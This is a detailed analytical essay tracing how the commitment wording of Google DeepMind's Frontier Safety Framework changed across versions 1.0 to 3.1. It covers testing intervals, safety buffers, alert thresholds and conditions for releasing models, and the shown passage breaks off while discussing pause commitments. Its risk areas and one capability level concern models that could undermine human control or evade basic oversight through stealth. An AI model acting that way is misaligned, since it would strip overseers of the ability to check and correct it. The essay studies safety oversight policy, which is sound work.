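# How the Commitment Language of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework Has Changed

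## What is the Frontier Safety Framework, and how can its wording be compared?

The Frontier Safety Framework is a public document that explains how Google tests its most capable AI models for severe risks, and what it does when a model comes close to posing one. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory and the maker of the Gemini models, maintains it. The framework covers the risks that a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, attack critical computer systems or manipulate people on a large scale; that it could speed up AI research faster than society can adapt; or that it could undermine human control. Google deals with other risks under its general AI Principles.

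Other companies have similar documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counts twelve of them. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Google published its first version that same month. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analyst's note on the latest text, lists Google as the third frontier AI company to adopt such a policy. Most of these policies name levels of dangerous capability, promise to test how close a model is to them, and describe the protections that follow.

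### The versions

Google published version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The text nearly tripled in length over that period.

| Version | Published | Pages | Characters (approx.) | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 7 | 20,000 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research |
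| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 9 | 30,000 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; machine learning research; deceptive alignment (exploratory) |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 16 | 43,000 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment (exploratory) |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 20 | 58,000 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment, now combined |

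Version 3.1 appears to be current. It is the latest on Google DeepMind's list, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, still found it to be the newest on 23 September 2026. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the vocabulary introduced in version 3.1. Google sometimes makes small changes to a version without renumbering it. On 21 March 2025, it fixed a wrong link in version 2.0 and noted the fix on the last page.

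Anyone comparing the versions has to work from the official PDFs, because Google's summaries sometimes change the wording. In the opening line of version 3.1, Google describes the Framework as a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks", while on its website Google DeepMind describes it as a set of protocols that "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable". The PDF also refers to mitigation plans by which severe risks are "adequately mitigated"; the website omits "adequately". Neither change looks like an attempt to mislead, and web pages tend to simplify, but a reader who quoted the website would credit Google with a firmer promise than the one in the PDF.

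The other difficulty is that Google has rearranged the framework from version to version. Version 2.0 dropped autonomy as a risk area, and Google explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) covered most of that risk. A sentence missing from its old place may appear elsewhere under a new name, so a comparison should track undertakings, meaning sentences in which Google says what it does, will do, intends to do or aims to do.

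### From a danger level to a release

All four versions follow the same sequence, though the details differ. Suppose Google, working under version 3.1, trains a model called Heron that is much better than its predecessors at writing and breaking software.

Before Heron exists, Google defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for cyber attacks. It traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. A model reaches the cyber CCL when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what an attacker would have in a world without generative AI. The CCL describes what a model can do without safeguards, so a model that reaches it can still be safe to release once safeguards are in place.

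In version 1.0, Google's general definition of CCLs was levels at which models "may pose heightened risk". From version 2.0 onwards, the definition refers to "heightened risk of severe harm". The added words formally narrow every undertaking that depends on a CCL, which is most of them, but the practical effect may be slight because the introduction to version 1.0 already tied CCLs to "severe risks".

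Google then tests Heron before its first release outside the company. The central tests are early warning evaluations, which measure how close a model is to a capability level. Google seeks to give Heron tools and extra computing power during these tests, so that the results reflect what people could get it to do in practice and not just what it does when asked plainly.

Google compares Heron's results with an alert threshold, which it sets a little below the CCL. A model that crosses the threshold may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. In version 1.0 Google called this a "pass" condition, although passing meant that a model had become more worrying. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks but did not reach the CCL, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When Google launched the Framework, Dragan, King and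 Dafoe (2024) described the risks in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* as beyond the reach of the models of the time.

If Heron also crosses the alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the CCL and writes a response plan. If Heron is still well short of the CCL and the risks remain acceptable, the plan may just move the alert threshold. If Heron is close to the CCL or has already reached it, the plan will consist mostly of security and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the safeguards Google trained in. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use. Google can train Heron to refuse certain requests, monitor what people do with it, close accounts, and block the tricks users find to get around its refusals.

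The last step is deciding whether to release Heron. If Heron has reached the CCL, Google prepares a safety case, which is a written argument, open to assessment, that the model's severe risks are now low enough. Google releases Heron only after what it calls "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The standard for a safety case has also changed slightly. Version 2.0 required it to show that risks were "minimised to an appropriate level". Version 3.0 changed this to "reduced to an appropriate level", and version 3.1 to "reduced to an acceptable level". "Minimised" suggests getting the risk as low as possible, which "reduced" does not, though "to an appropriate level" already weakened that suggestion in version 2.0.

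Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. In an April 2026 addition to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), Google said TCLs are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation to evade basic oversight. A model that reaches only a TCL goes through a similar process, scaled to the smaller risk, and doesn't need a safety case. There is no TCL for cyber attacks, so only the higher threshold applies to Heron.

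### How firm is a verb?

For each of these steps, Google might have written that it does something, will do it, hopes to do it or could do it. Here are the Framework's verbs, ordered roughly from firm to loose.

- "We conduct" and "we will". The present tense describes what Google does now, and "will" promises what it is going to do. A strict reader could separate them, since a true account of today's practice promises nothing about next year. But Google puts the present tense into a standing procedure, and it is fair to read it as a statement that the practice continues. In both cases the sentence turns out false if Google does not do the thing.
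- "We would". Google answers a hypothetical: if a certain situation came about, this is how it would act. Google used the form in version 1.0 for a model that gets ahead of its safeguards. It is nearly as firm as "we will", with some room left by the fact that the situation has not arisen.
- "We intend" and "we aim". These report a purpose. Google can miss the target without having broken its word, so long as it was trying. "We seek" and "we strive", which also occur, belong here.
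- "We may". Google keeps an option open. No conduct could ever breach such a sentence, because acting and not acting both fit it.
- "We recommend" and "developers should". Here Google gives advice to the whole industry, itself included, and it becomes hard to say whether it has undertaken anything on its own account.

The order of the last two, "we may" and recommendations, is debatable. Unlike "we may", a recommendation states what Google thinks is right, and Google would look foolish if it ignored its own published advice. Recommendations rank last because "we may" still names Google as the one who acts.

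Keywords alone don't determine where a sentence falls on the scale. "May" and "we expect" often introduce forecasts, as in "models may pose heightened risk", which contain no commitment to grade. One of the firmest sentences in version 3.1 has neither "we" nor "will": external deployments "take place only after" the governance function has approved the remaining risk. It belongs at the top of the scale, with "we conduct".

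This scale comes from the reader, not from Google. Engineers who write technical standards often define such words explicitly. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines a short list of them for the documents that specify how the internet works. "Must" marks an absolute requirement. "Should" marks something an engineer can depart from, but only for a good reason and after weighing the consequences. "May" marks something optional. Documents that follow the convention say so near the start, so engineers who disagree about a "should" can look up its meaning.

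Google doesn't define its verbs in any version of the Framework. Version 3.1 has a three-page glossary that defines models, thresholds, response plans, safety cases and types of deployment, but not "will", "aim" or "recommend". The Framework does serve a different purpose from an internet standard, which tells thousands of strangers how to build things that must work together. Google is describing its own conduct and can change the description when it likes. Still, outsiders have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, which people can reasonably interpret differently.

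### What else to ask of an undertaking

The verb is only one part of the sentence. Four questions bring out the rest:

1. Who acts? It may be Google, a named committee, the industry, or nobody in particular, as when Google writes in version 1.0 that models "are tested periodically".
2. What triggers it? A trigger is the event or measurement that brings the undertaking into play, such as a test result, a date or a planned release.
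3. What qualifies it? A qualifier narrows the undertaking or leaves it to Google's judgment. "Where appropriate" and "as needed" are the common ones.
4. Could an outsider tell that Google had broken it?

The last question matters most for anyone who wants to hold Google to its text, and the answer depends on the trigger and the qualifier at least as much as on the verb. For example, version 3.1 includes the words "We conduct our risk management process as appropriate". The verb is firm and it is clear who acts, but the wording doesn't specify when Google must act. The rest of the sentence mentions "various checkpoints or versions of a model, both before and after deployment", which covers the whole life of a model without identifying any particular moment. If a critic found that Google had skipped a checkpoint, Google could reply that a check was not appropriate at that point, and nothing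 in the sentence would show the reply to be wrong.

The sentence "We aim to have this initial framework implemented by early 2025", from version 1.0, commits Google only to trying, but its date gives readers a point at which to check the result. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, Google DeepMind reported that it had built the Framework into the way it evaluates models such as Gemini 2.0. The check is imperfect because Google never said what would count as "implemented". Even so, the sentence is easier to check than one qualified by "as appropriate", despite its weaker verb.

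Judging version 3.1 on that one statement would be unfair, though. Two subsections later, under "Inherent Risk Assessment", Google ties a closer assessment of a model's capabilities to an event that outsiders can see, the first external release of a new frontier model. A footnote exempts some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A sentence that seems to commit Google to nothing may get its trigger from nearby text, and a footnote may then narrow that trigger, so the four questions need to cover the whole passage, including its footnotes.

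## Which words of commitment does each version use?

Google does not use the word "commit", in any form, in any of the four versions of the Framework.

The table includes verbs only where Google describes its own conduct. It excludes forecasts about what models may do and the opening statement of what the Framework "aims to address". It also excludes headings and column titles, but includes footnotes and the version 3.1 glossary. For "recommend" and "appropriate", however, it includes every use outside a heading, along with related words such as "recommendations" and "appropriately", because Google addresses its recommendations to the whole industry and applies "appropriate" to almost anything. The figures in brackets are rates per 10,000 characters, to adjust for the text's growth.

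| Word | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "commit" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "recommend" | 0 | 12 (4.0) | 11 (2.6) | 12 (2.1) |
| "we will" | 9 (4.5) | 5 (1.7) | 7 (1.6) | 8 (1.4) |
| "we aim" and Google's other stated aims | 5 (2.5) | 3 (1.0) | 1 (0.2) | 1 (0.2) |
| "we intend to" | 1 (0.5) | 2 (0.7) | 0 | 0 |
| "we may", leaving an option open | 0 | 4 (1.3) | 6 (1.4) | 9 (1.6) |
| "may", in any sentence about what Google does | about 2 (1.0) | about 13 (4.3) | about 20 (4.7) | about 30 (5.2) |
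| "appropriate" | 8 (4.0) | 14 (4.7) | 27 (6.3) | 29 (5.0) |

"May" has two rows because the framework often uses the word without naming Google. For example, version 2.0 includes the phrase "automated monitoring may be applied". Google would apply the monitoring, but a search for "we may" wouldn't find the phrase. The wider row includes such cases, but its numbers are approximate because borderline cases required some judgment.

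Most of the change came between versions 1.0 and 2.0, when the rate of "we will" fell by more than half, the rate of "may" roughly quadrupled, and "recommend" first appeared. Since then, the use of "may" and "recommend" has grown roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The number of times "may" appears more than doubled between versions 2.0 and 3.1, mostly because the document got longer.

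### No version says "commit"

The word counts show no earlier use of "commit" in the Framework that "recommend" could have replaced. They cover only wording, so they don't rule out a shift from commitments to recommendations in substance.

A company can make a commitment without using the word, just as someone who says "I will pay you back on Friday" has made one. When Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety plans, complained in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that version 1.0 "doesn't contain commitments", he was right about the vocabulary, but that doesn't settle whether Google committed itself to anything. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) take the broader view of commitment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, and gave "we will"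 more credit than "we may consider". On that reading, version 1.0 contains at least nine possible commitments, and each should be judged by what Google said it would do.

The count in the "recommend" row fell by one between versions 2.0 and 3.0, but the word's scope narrowed from the whole Framework to a single subject. In version 2.0, Google twice called the whole set of protocols its "recommended approach" and described some of the mitigations as "recommendations for the industry collectively". In version 3.0, Google cut "recommended approach" to "approach" and dropped the phrase about the industry. All eleven remaining uses concern how well developers should protect a model's weights. The language for everything else became only slightly firmer, since "our current understanding and approach" does not promise much either.

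### The announcements are firmer than the PDFs

Google does talk about commitment when it announces a version. In May 2024, Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google's AI Principles "commit us to pursuing widespread benefit while mitigating risks", and that measures like the Framework would ensure Google kept meeting "these commitments". In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues applied the word to the Framework itself, writing that it "represents our continued commitment" to a scientific approach to AI risk. They also said Google was "committed to responsibly developing our technologies" and would "remain committed to working collaboratively". Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the web page that lists the versions, also mentions a "commitment to protecting our users".

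None of these statements ties the word to a specific act, such as running a test or holding back a release. A commitment to work collaboratively, for example, is too vague for anyone to tell when Google has stopped keeping it. The announcements use the word, but they give readers looking for the commitments missing from the PDFs very little to check.

The posts also tend to drop qualifiers, as the website does. In version 3.0, Google applies mitigations "where appropriate, before CCLs are reached". In the post announcing that version, Flynn and colleagues omitted "where appropriate" and wrote that Google continues to apply them "before specific CCL thresholds are reached". Similarly, Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 post that after a release "we continue to review and update the safeguards and safety case". In the PDF published the same day, the safety case "will be updated" but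 the safeguards only "may be updated as well".

The differences between post and PDF do not always favour Google. The February 2025 post said that "some aspects" of Google DeepMind's security might exceed the levels it recommends, while the PDF makes the bigger claim that its "overall security posture" may "commonly exceed" them. The post also described a safety case as showing that risks had been minimised to an "acceptable" level, where the PDF had "appropriate". The PDF's definition did not use "acceptable" until version 3.1, fourteen months later. Perhaps Google changed its standard in April 2026, but it seems more likely that its writers had been treating the two words as interchangeable all along.

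Outside commentators also make the Framework's language firmer. The summary at the top of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google as having committed to a higher security standard, where the verb in the PDF is "recommend". The analyst reads carefully and later criticises the Framework for its limited external accountability, but "commit" slips in because it is the natural word for what a safety policy is supposed to do.

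### What can an aim with a date be held to?

The clearest difference between a post and a PDF is the word "fully". In version 1.0, Google stated the early-2025 aim twice, on the first page and under "Future work", and wrote "implemented" both times. In the post published the same day, Dragan and colleagues wrote "fully implemented".

Both wordings committed Google only to trying, but the date limited how long it could go without giving an answer. Without a date, the aim could have stayed open for years with no answer due.

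The word "fully" makes the commitment stricter. Suppose Google had built the tests by early 2025 but had not worked out which safeguards went with which danger level. It could defend saying the framework was "implemented", since a company can implement a policy and still have gaps in it, but not that it was "fully implemented".

In version 1.0, Google described several levels of security and deployment mitigations and said it would develop plans matching them to the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 2.0, released in February 2025, included a recommended security level for each misuse CCL but no longer had deployment levels. Google instead applied one process to every misuse CCL, adapted from the second deployment level in version 1.0, and explained why in a footnote. This may well be a better design, but it means Google replaced part of the initial framework before completing it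 as described.

Google's report that February matches the PDF better than the post. Google DeepMind said it had "implemented" the Framework in how it evaluates models, but the sentence does not mention security or repeat the word "fully". The aim in the PDF was therefore probably met, while the aim in the post can't be confirmed from what Google published. The PDF's aim should carry more weight because the PDF is the Framework and the post is publicity for it. But three named Google DeepMind staff signed the post on the same day, so it was not unreasonable for readers to take them at their word.

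Only version 1.0 gives a calendar date by which Google aims to complete any work, though versions from 3.0 onward include a yearly cycle for revisiting the text.

### Why the counts mislead

"We will" can introduce a central commitment or a trivial one. Of the nine "we will" sentences in version 1.0, six are purely about building or revising the Framework. In these, Google commits to define a set of tests, expand the list of CCLs, publish revisions, and "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties". Although "will" is the firmest verb on the scale, a single meeting would arguably satisfy that last commitment. In version 3.1, six of the eight "we will" sentences concern what Google does with an actual model, such as assessing how close it is to a CCL once it crosses an alert threshold. Three did in version 1.0.

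Repetition inflates even that comparison. Two of the six are the same sentence, about when Google will deem its deployment mitigations adequate, repeated almost word for word in the sections on misuse and machine learning research. Each time Google models a new section on an old one, it copies the verbs too. Version 1.0 has the same problem on a smaller scale, since two of its five aims are the early-2025 sentence printed twice.

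Counting "we will" also misses commitments that Google writes in the present tense. "We conduct", used to describe testing or assessing models, does not appear in the first two versions but appears five times in each of the last two. In 2024 Google was describing a system it had not yet built, so it naturally used the future tense. Some of the drop in "we will" would be expected once the system existed.

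"Appropriate" is harder to interpret than any of the verbs. Its count more than tripled between version 1.0 and version 3.1, but many of the uses don't give Google a way out of a commitment. For example, "the appropriate governance function" refers vaguely to a committee without making its approval optional. The uses that do let Google decide whether to act are mostly "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", which rose from three to five, six and then seven, slightly more slowly than the text grew. The overall rate of "appropriate" fell between version 3.0 and version 3.1, but this did not tighten the commitments much. In four places, bringing risk to an "appropriate level" became bringing it to an "acceptable level", which leaves Google as much discretion as before.

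The number of aims fell from five to one. An aim is a soft undertaking, but removing these did not make the framework firmer, because none of the five became a "will". Two were copies of the early-2025 sentence, which expired. Version 2.0 replaced the aim to test at set intervals with an intention to test "regularly", with no number. The other two, about improving future versions, disappeared when Google cut the "Future work" section from version 3.0. The one aim in the current text, to share information with governments in some circumstances, was not among the original five. It developed from a sentence in version 1.0 in which Google was still "exploring internal policies" on whom to alert, so it is a stronger commitment than the earlier wording.

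Counting commitment words can miss a deleted commitment. In version 1.0, Google wrote that it intended "to take steps to forecast the arrival of CCLs" so that it could prepare. This was a modest but sensible commitment, because the security that the higher levels call for takes a long time to build. Google removed the sentence in version 2.0 and has not replaced it since. Yet the count of "we intend to" rose from one to two that year, because two new sentences about testing used the phrase.

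Finally, a search for "we will" can miss even a clear weakening of a commitment. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and marked Google down for changing what happens to safety cases after release. In version 2.0, a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" (red-teaming means having people attack the safeguards to find weaknesses). In version 3.0, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which is Google's term for watching a model in use. This made updates optional and left the decision to Google. The search misses the change because the subject of the old sentence was "the safety case", and the count of "we will" rose from five to seven between the two versions. In version 3.1, Google removed "if deemed necessary" and added information about incidents as a reason to update, but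 kept "may".

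## How often did Google say it would test its models?

Only version 1.0 of the Framework specifies how often Google aimed to test its models. Google wrote, "We are aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute", and also "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". It dropped both figures less than nine months later. The language about testing has since become much firmer, but Google now commits to testing for a release rather than at set intervals.

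### A sixfold increase in effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers treat it as a rough guide to ability because models have improved fairly predictably with larger training runs, a pattern described by scaling laws. But a better training method can produce a better model from the same amount of calculation, and effective compute is meant to account for this. In a footnote to version 1.0, Google defined it as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and compute into a single figure. If Google repeated a training run with a method twice as efficient, effective compute would double even though the amount of calculation stayed the same.

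Because 6x is a ratio, the tests get further apart in effective compute as models grow. If the first model has an effective compute of 1, the tests come at 6, 36 and 216. In the same footnote, Google very roughly equates a sixfold increase with a model 2 to 2.5 times the size. Google didn't explain how it got this estimate, but it fits a common rule of thumb. Developers usually spend extra compute on both a larger model and more data. If the two grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45.

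The three-month rule covered fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main training run. Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than the main run but can still change what a model can do, so a rule based on compute alone could leave a model untested for a long time. Google did not say whether "3 months of fine-tuning progress" meant three calendar months or the improvement that three months of work normally brings.

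### How large is the safety buffer?

A model tested at intervals could cross a Critical Capability Level (CCL) between two tests. To address this, version 1.0 described a "safety buffer", meaning that the early warning evaluations would flag a model well before it reached the CCL. Another footnote set the buffer at the same size as the testing interval. Google would design tests that it was confident a model would trigger before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL.

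The scheme works only if the alarm goes off early enough to cover the gap between tests. Suppose a model would reach the cyber CCL at an effective compute of 100. The alarm must then go off by about 17, a sixth of that. If Google tests the model at 15 and the alarm does not go off, the next test comes at 90, still short of the CCL. If Google tested only at every tenfold increase and kept the same alarm threshold, the next test would come at 150, and the model would have passed the CCL unnoticed. In general, if a model raises no alarm at effective compute C and would reach the CCL at L, then C is less than L/6, so the next test, at 6C, comes before L.

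The testing interval therefore determines how early the alert has to trigger. Google still mentions a "safety buffer" in versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if the buffer is "no longer adequate", but it no longer states the buffer's size. Stelling and colleagues gave version 3.0 a score of 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because Google did not describe the buffer or explain what determines how often it tests.

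Even a numerical buffer depends on models improving fairly smoothly. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this assumption "approximate continuity". It expects no large, sudden jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. That assumption seems reasonable for general capabilities, but a particular dangerous skill could still appear abruptly. For example, a model that can complete nine steps of a ten-step attack may be of little use to an amateur until it can complete the tenth.

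### From "every 6x" to "regularly"

In version 2.0, Google wrote, "We intend to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly". An intention commits Google to about as much as an aim, but the commitment on timing became weaker. "Regularly" rules out testing a model only once, but a company that tested once a year could fairly say it tested regularly.

Google also said it intended to evaluate any of these models that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities". Version 1.0 had no separate rule for such an increase between scheduled tests. The extra evaluation could catch one, but only if Google already suspected it.

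Testing during training became less certain. Under version 1.0, Google aimed to test a model at each sixfold increase in effective compute, which a large training run would reach at least once. Under version 2.0, it intended to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training only "where appropriate". Google used footnotes to explain other removals in version 2.0, but did not add one to explain the new wording on testing.

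### A test for each new model

Version 3.0 uses a firmer verb and ties the assessment to a specific event. Google wrote that "we conduct a risk assessment for the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. It conducts another assessment for later versions of the same model if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This continues until Google retires the model or releases a more capable one.

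To find out whether a new version has improved that much, Google runs a less demanding set of general tests, including automated benchmarks for things like coding and reasoning. It might do this after pre-training (the main training run) or post-training (fine-tuning and related work). The results help Google decide whether to run the full assessment.

Stelling and colleagues object to making the frequency of tests depend on noticing jumps in capability. By the time a company notices a jump, they argue, it may be too large for the company's safeguards to handle. Google uses benchmarks to look for jumps, so the objection is somewhat weaker than it would be against a company that didn't look. But the benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so Google has to assume that a dangerous skill won't improve much unless the model's general scores change too. Testing at fixed intervals would catch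 some of the cases where that assumption fails.

### Version 3.1 adds a second condition

In version 3.0, Google said that a materially improved model needed another assessment because the improvement might have undermined Google's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. In version 3.1, Google made this reason a condition, so a later version of a model now needs a full assessment if it has materially improved and Google also believes that the improvement "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risks.

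The change makes practical sense. If an update makes a model much better at translating poetry, rerunning the bioweapons tests would probably waste time, yet version 3.0 seemed to require it. But the new condition depends on what Google believes. Under version 3.0, a critic who showed that an update had sharply raised a model's performance had a strong case that Google had to assess the model again. Under version 3.1, the critic would also have to show what Google thought about the risk. The word "could" makes this slightly easier, because Google only has to believe that the improvement might matter.

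The glossary makes the condition harder to apply. Its example of an improvement that would undermine Google's justification is a version "reaching a CCL that the previous version of the model had not reached". But Google is supposed to use the full assessment to find out whether a version has reached a CCL. It can avoid this circularity by running a lighter set of early warning evaluations first, though it says only that it "may" do so.

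Other changes in the same passage made the undertaking stronger:

- Google now compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. Version 3.0 did not specify the comparison, so a series of small updates could have added up to a large change without any one of them looking material.
- Google "conducts" the cheaper check after post-training runs, where in version 3.0 such a run "may" trigger it. The glossary softens this to "typically", and the passage no longer mentions pre-training runs.
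- The undertaking to reassess later versions no longer lapses when Google releases a more capable model. It does, however, now cover only versions that Google releases outside the company.

Google also changed "for" to "prior to" in the phrase "for the first external deployment". This mostly makes explicit what version 3.0 implied, since an assessment completed after deployment could not have informed the decision to deploy.

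The footnote on low-risk releases lets Google skip the full assessment for a release to a few trusted testers, for example, but only if its governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability level. The wording leaves a small gap, because a release to testers could count as the "first external deployment", and the rule doesn't specifically cover the wider release that follows. Reading this as permission to skip the assessment altogether would be unreasonable, but a clearer sentence would have ruled that reading out.

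None of this is obvious from the change log in version 3.1, where Google says only that it "included more detail on our risk management process". Rijo described that entry as editorial. The analyst's note *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the clearer account of when and how Google reassesses new versions, but Google also changed the rule for reassessing them.

### One model under all four versions

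In this example, Google has just tested an early version of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section. It then trains Heron until its effective compute is 30 times higher, fine-tunes it for seven months and releases it. After one more month of fine-tuning, Google releases an update.

| Version | When the wording calls for a test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | At 6x effective compute; after three and six months of fine-tuning | 3 |
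| 2.0 | "Regularly", and if there may be an exceptional increase in capabilities | No countable number |
| 3.0 | For the release; again for the update if it is materially better | 1 or 2 |
| 3.1 | Before the release; again for the update if it is materially better and Google believes this could undermine its case for accepting the risk | 1 or 2 |

Version 1.0 produces the most tests, but their timing is not ideal. The second compute-based test would come at 36x, which Heron never reaches, so Google would finish the main training run without testing the result. The next test comes three months into fine-tuning, by which time Heron's effective compute has also grown fivefold since the last test. The buffer allows for a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning, but may not allow for both together. Google could have closed the gap by testing at the end of the main run, but the wording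 did not require it.

The wording in version 1.0 doesn't call for a test at release either. Heron goes on sale after a month of fine-tuning since its last test, and the update comes out two months after that test. Google would have relied on the buffer to cover both. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 are clearly better on this point, because Google now says it tests for public release, the most important stage for a commercial model.

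Google no longer makes a definite commitment to test a model in the months before its release. Heron could be dangerous well before then, because someone could steal its weights or Google's own engineers could rely on it to write important code. A late test also leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Under the "as appropriate" wording of version 3.1, Google could test Heron after three months of fine-tuning, but skipping that test would not clearly breach the framework. Google does say that it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of a model that has reached the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness, and that these will take high-risk uses inside the company into account. But it again doesn't specify how often, and it first has to discover that the model has reached that level.

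The 6x figure in version 1.0 would have been of limited use to outsiders, because only Google could calculate the effective compute of its models. A journalist could not have caught Google missing the mark, but an auditor, a regulator or a worried employee could have compared the company's records with the published figure. A release date is much easier to check because everyone can see it. The verb also affects what a missed test would mean. Missing all three of Heron's tests under version 1.0 would have meant falling short of an aim, whereas skipping the test before a full public release under version 3.1 would make Google's description of what it does false.

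### Google still tests at intervals

Google seems to have kept testing at a regular interval in practice. In its Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, published in February 2026, Google said it evaluates models "at a fixed cadence" and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, but it did not give the interval. It explained the buffer much as it had in version 1.0, saying that if a model stays below the alert threshold, it assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the CCL.

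Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, three months before the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, and Google said it had run a full evaluation for each model. The gap matches the old fine-tuning interval, but two publication dates are not enough to establish a schedule. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so Google also fully tested an improved successor instead of relying on the earlier results.

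The Gemini 3 Pro report also shows that Google DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests on an earlier version of the model. Its general capability tests found no material change between that version and the final one, so it ran only limited extra CBRN tests on the model it released. These gave it no reason to repeat the full set. This is defensible, since full evaluations take time and developers keep adjusting a model until late in the process, but it means that the undertaking to assess a model before release is looser than it sounds. Version 3.1 appears to permit the same practice, because under its glossary "model" may refer to a checkpoint or version of the model.

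Google has also used its option to test more often. It increased the frequency of its evaluations after Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, according to a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Without a published baseline, readers cannot tell how big the increase was.

Google can also change the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the threshold for CBRN weapons, though Google DeepMind concluded after further analysis that the model had not reached the CCL. Under version 3.0, Google then recalibrated the threshold to focus on the additional harm expected in the real world. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but did not cross the new threshold. The new threshold may well be a better measure of danger, but Google no longer says how much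 warning a threshold should give, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the buffer got smaller.

### Should Google have kept the numbers?

In his review of version 2.0, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of the document but considered the loss of the 6x and three-month figures a step backwards. He already thought 6x was too wide a gap. He accepted that a rigid rule would sometimes require a pointless test, but he still wanted a hard commitment because he did not think the public had enough reason to trust AI companies to decide when to run safety tests.

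Effective compute has weaknesses as a trigger for testing. It is an estimate based on scaling laws that may not carry over when a developer changes a model's design, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a model had reached the 6x mark. It also tracks general performance, while the Framework is about particular dangers. A modest amount of training on the wrong material could make a model more dangerous without bringing it near a sixfold increase in effective compute.

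A training-based measure can also miss improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools or letting it spend longer on a problem. Google's full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro focused on Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computation to reason before answering. According to the model card, the model did considerably worse in the cyber tests with Deep Think than without it once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computation. That result would have been hard to predict with a formula, which is a reason to let testers decide what to test and when.

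Other companies had different rules for when to test. In its late-2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, while OpenAI tested every model covered by its framework before deployment. Anthropic has since replaced that policy and is now on version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, so Anthropic's thresholds may no longer apply.

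The weaknesses of effective compute are a good reason to add other triggers, but a weaker reason to have no maximum interval. Google could say that it tests its frontier models at least every three months during development, and sooner if they improve quickly or gain a new way of working. Its testers could still do more, and the schedule would not depend on an estimate of effective compute. Google says it already tests at a fixed cadence, so publishing the interval would reduce its flexibility only slightly unless it expects to miss some of the tests.

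## What did Google say it would do when a model reached a danger level?

Google is now much clearer about when it will release a dangerous model than about when it would stop building one. In version 1.0 of the Framework, it said it would pause work on a model whose capabilities outpaced its safeguards, or take other steps to the same end. Since version 3.0, it has not mentioned a pause. Its condition for releasing a dangerous model was originally one entry in an illustrative table, and is now a rule for every release outside the company.

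### Did the "or" in version 1.0 leave a way round?

Google said in version 1.0 that a model might trigger an alert "before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready". In that case, it wrote, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise set of early warning evaluations.

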